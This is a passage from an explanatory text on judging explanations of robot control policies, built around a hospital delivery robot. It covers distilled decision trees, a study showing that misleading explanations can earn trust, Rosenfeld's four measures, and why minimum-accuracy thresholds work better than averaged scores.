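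A readable policy may also control movement less well than its return suggests. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, each leaf of the tree gives one fixed force, so the number of leaves limits how finely the controller can vary its force. The network holds a pole upright, while the tree lets it rock within a range. This limit wouldn't affect the delivery robot, which has only three actions, but if its policy set an exact speed, a tree with eight leaves could offer at most eight speeds.

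The delivery robot's eight readings all have a plain meaning, so the robot is a good candidate for a readable policy. Before she spends months explaining the network, the engineer should train a readable policy and compare its deliveries and close passes with the network's. She should expect less from a readable policy on a robot that walks or steers by camera. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) lists interpretable reinforcement learning among ten technical challenges for the field.

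### How a well-liked explanation can mislead

If the network stays in control of the robot, an explanation can match nearly all the network's actions and still give the wrong reasons for them. People may even trust the explanation because those reasons are wrong. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) showed this outside robotics, with a classifier that labelled defendants as safe or unsafe to release on bail.

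They first asked 47 law students which of 37 features such a model should use. The students most wanted it to ignore race and gender, and to consider earlier jail terms and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that did the reverse. They wrote it as a set of readable rules, so that they could show it to some participants and find out what people thought of the real thing. For the others, they generated three explanations that matched its outputs almost perfectly but mentioned different features. In the main experiment, 41 of the students each saw the model or one explanation, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it:

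| What they saw | Agreement with the model | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Would trust it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | Mentioned | Not mentioned | 9.1% |
| First explanation | 97.3% | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | 70% |
| Second explanation | 98.9% | Mentioned | Mentioned | 10% |
| Third explanation | 98.2% | Not mentioned | Mentioned | 88% |

Each group had only about ten people, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference between 10 and 88 per cent is too large to dismiss. Agreement was nearly the same for all three explanations, so it can't account for the difference. Participants had also read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. Six other students could ask for explanations of particular groups of defendants, and only one of them trusted the model.

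An explanation that always agrees with a model can still mislead if features occur together. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this using a case in which two features always have the same value. The model uses the forbidden feature and the explanation names the acceptable one, but their outputs never differ. The hospital robot raises the same problem because people and narrow gaps occur together beside parked beds. Nurses will prefer "stops for people" to "stops for narrow gaps", but no one can tell from the robot's log which is true.

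The proof applies to any rule that turns inputs into outputs, including a robot's policy, but the trust figures may not apply to robots. Baier, Keane and colleagues point out in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* that methods designed for single decisions don't show how an action serves an agent's long-term objective or how the agent expects to handle the consequences. Nurses also see the robot every day, so they could catch a false explanation when the robot stops at a gap with nobody there. Until then, a hospital that lets nurses vote for their favourite explanation may well choose the false one.

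### Rosenfeld's four measures

Rosenfeld offers a ready-made set of measures that don't depend on anyone's opinion. He worries that user studies suffer from confirmation bias, particularly when the explanation doesn't follow the system's real logic, and proposes these measures either alone or alongside such studies:

| Measure | What it covers | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| D | Difference in performance between the black-box model and a transparent one | The difference |
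| R | Number of rules in the explanation | λ for each rule above a free allowance |
| F | Number of features behind the explanation | λ for each feature above a free allowance |
| S | Stability of the explanation when the data change slightly | λ × (1 − similarity) |

The evaluator chooses λ, which sets how heavily complexity counts. In Rosenfeld's example, λ is 0.005 and the first rule carries no penalty, so an explanation with five rules loses 4 × 0.005 = 0.02 from its performance score.

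Stability is the most useful addition to the tests in the earlier sections. The delivery robot's engineer can draw a new sample from the log, fit the tree again and compare the features. If the first tree uses distance, heading and gap, and the second uses distance, gap and speed, they share two of four features, a similarity of 0.5. With λ at 0.02, the penalty is 0.01. More importantly, she learns that the first tree's use of heading may be an accident of the sample.

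D is less helpful for judging whether an explanation is true. Rosenfeld treats two models as equivalent when they perform equally well, yet Bastani and colleagues' decision tree for Pong matched its network's perfect score but had a fault that the network lacked.

The set also has no measure of how well people predict the robot's behaviour, how long they take to read the explanation, or how accurate the explanation is in critical states. Rosenfeld discusses different users and suggests studies to set λ for them, but the four measures themselves would give an explanation the same score for a nurse and an engineer. He also suggests combining the measures into a composite score, which creates another problem.

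### Why an average can reward falsehood

Suppose the hospital has three explanations of the delivery robot's behaviour and has tested them on nurses. The figures are invented. Agreement is the share of the robot's actions that the explanation matches when people are near the robot.

| Explanation | Agreement near people | Prediction gain | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tree | 84% | 14 points | 20 seconds |
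| Long tree | 97% | 3 points | 180 seconds |
| Text summary | 71% | 16 points | 12 seconds |

The hospital has to put these figures on one scale before averaging them. It could divide each explanation's prediction gain by the best gain, 16 points, and divide the shortest reading time, 12 seconds, by each explanation's reading time. The short tree then scores (0.84 + 0.875 + 0.60) / 3 = 0.77, the long tree scores 0.41, and the text scores (0.71 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 0.90.

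The text ranks first, although it is wrong about the robot in 29 of every 100 situations with people nearby. It would still rank just above the short tree if its agreement fell to 32 per cent, which is worse than picking one of the three actions at random. The ranking lets each second saved in reading offset some of the text's false statements, but a nurse who acts on a false statement gets no benefit from having read it quickly.

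Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem. The short tree would score higher than the text only if agreement had more than two-thirds of the total weight. Even at 70 per cent, a text that matched the robot in 75 per cent of situations would again score higher than the tree.

### A minimum first, then a comparison

A safer procedure treats accuracy as a condition for entering the comparison:

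1. For each audience, use the specification to set a minimum accuracy in critical states and a maximum reading time, before seeing any results.
2. Measure the accuracy of the exact version that people will read, and test its stated reasons by altering the states. Drop any explanation that misses the minimum or gives a false reason.
3. Test the rest on members of that audience, and drop any that take too long.
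4. Compare those that remain on prediction gain and reading time. If one has the larger gain and another is quicker, choose the larger gain, unless the difference in gain is too small to matter.
5. If none remains, improve the explanations or simplify the policy. Don't lower the minimum.

The ward operator in this example has 30 seconds to read the explanation before she lets the robot into her corridor, and she needs at least 80 per cent agreement near people. The text's agreement is too low and the long tree takes too long to read, so she gets the short tree. The engineer has days but needs 95 per cent agreement, which only the long tree provides. The long tree helped nurses very little, but engineers may learn more from it, and the hospital should test that separately. The text has the largest gain and the shortest reading time, but its agreement is too low for either audience.

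The text can have the largest gain because the forecasting test also includes situations without people, which the text may describe well. The hospital should therefore report the gain near people separately. None of the three explanations would suit a nurse who has ten seconds to decide whether to pause the robot, so she has to rely on what she learned earlier.

Engineers already use the same order when they simplify controllers. *dtControl2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) lets the user set the largest acceptable loss of performance, ε, and then searches for a small decision tree within that limit. In one example, a robot on a hillside has to reach a repair site without hitting obstacles, and has a 10 per cent chance of sliding downhill at each move. An exact tree has 33 nodes. Leaving out positions that the robot never reaches, along with other simplifications, reduces it to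 21 without any loss of performance. If the user accepts a drop of 0.001 in the chance of success, five nodes are enough. The robot then goes up to the top edge, right, and down.

With the smallest tree, the robot runs a slight risk of sliding into an obstacle. Even a loss of one delivery in a thousand means about one every 20 days for a robot that makes 50 deliveries a day. The hospital should therefore set its limit for situations near people, because failures there may not show up in an overall average.

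Ringer and Tokic use a similar safeguard when they prune. Their method removes the least-used branches, runs the smaller tree, and rejects the cut if the return falls too far. One limit applies to the loss from each cut and another to the total loss. If the original return is 100, for example, the first cut might have to leave at least 95, and no later cut could take it below 80. The limits matter because some rarely used branches are crucial. In the hospital, those are likely to be the branches for people close to the robot.

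### Objections to the short tree

Rudin would probably reject the short tree as well, because near people it is wrong 16 per cent of the time. She argues that if even a tenth of explanations are wrong, people can't trust any of them, because they don't know which ones are wrong.

The engineer can reduce this problem by finding where the errors occur. Suppose that in 100 encounters, 20 end at the same leaf, and the tree is wrong in 12 of those. She replaces that leaf's action with "can't tell, be ready to pause". The tree now gives an answer in 80 encounters and is right in 76 of them, or 95 per cent. The nurse gets no forecast in the other 20, but she knows which ones they are. The engineer has to test the new tree on fresh encounters, because she chose the leaf after seeing the errors in these 100.

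The number of encounters also affects whether the tree passes. With 100 independent encounters, a score of 84 per cent is compatible with a true rate of about 76 to 90 per cent, so the true rate may be below the minimum. With 400, the range is about 80 to 87 per cent. The hospital should compare the lower end of the range with its minimum.

A minimum level of agreement doesn't distinguish harmless errors from dangerous ones, so the operator's specification should set a separate limit on predictions that the robot will stop when it actually continues.

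Giving the operator and the engineer different trees also has a drawback, because the trees will sometimes disagree. The short tree is wrong in 16 per cent of situations near people and the long one in 3 per cent, so they must disagree in 13 to 19 per cent of those situations. After a close pass, the nurse and the engineer could each point to a tree that supports their account. They should settle the disagreement by running the logged state through the policy itself.
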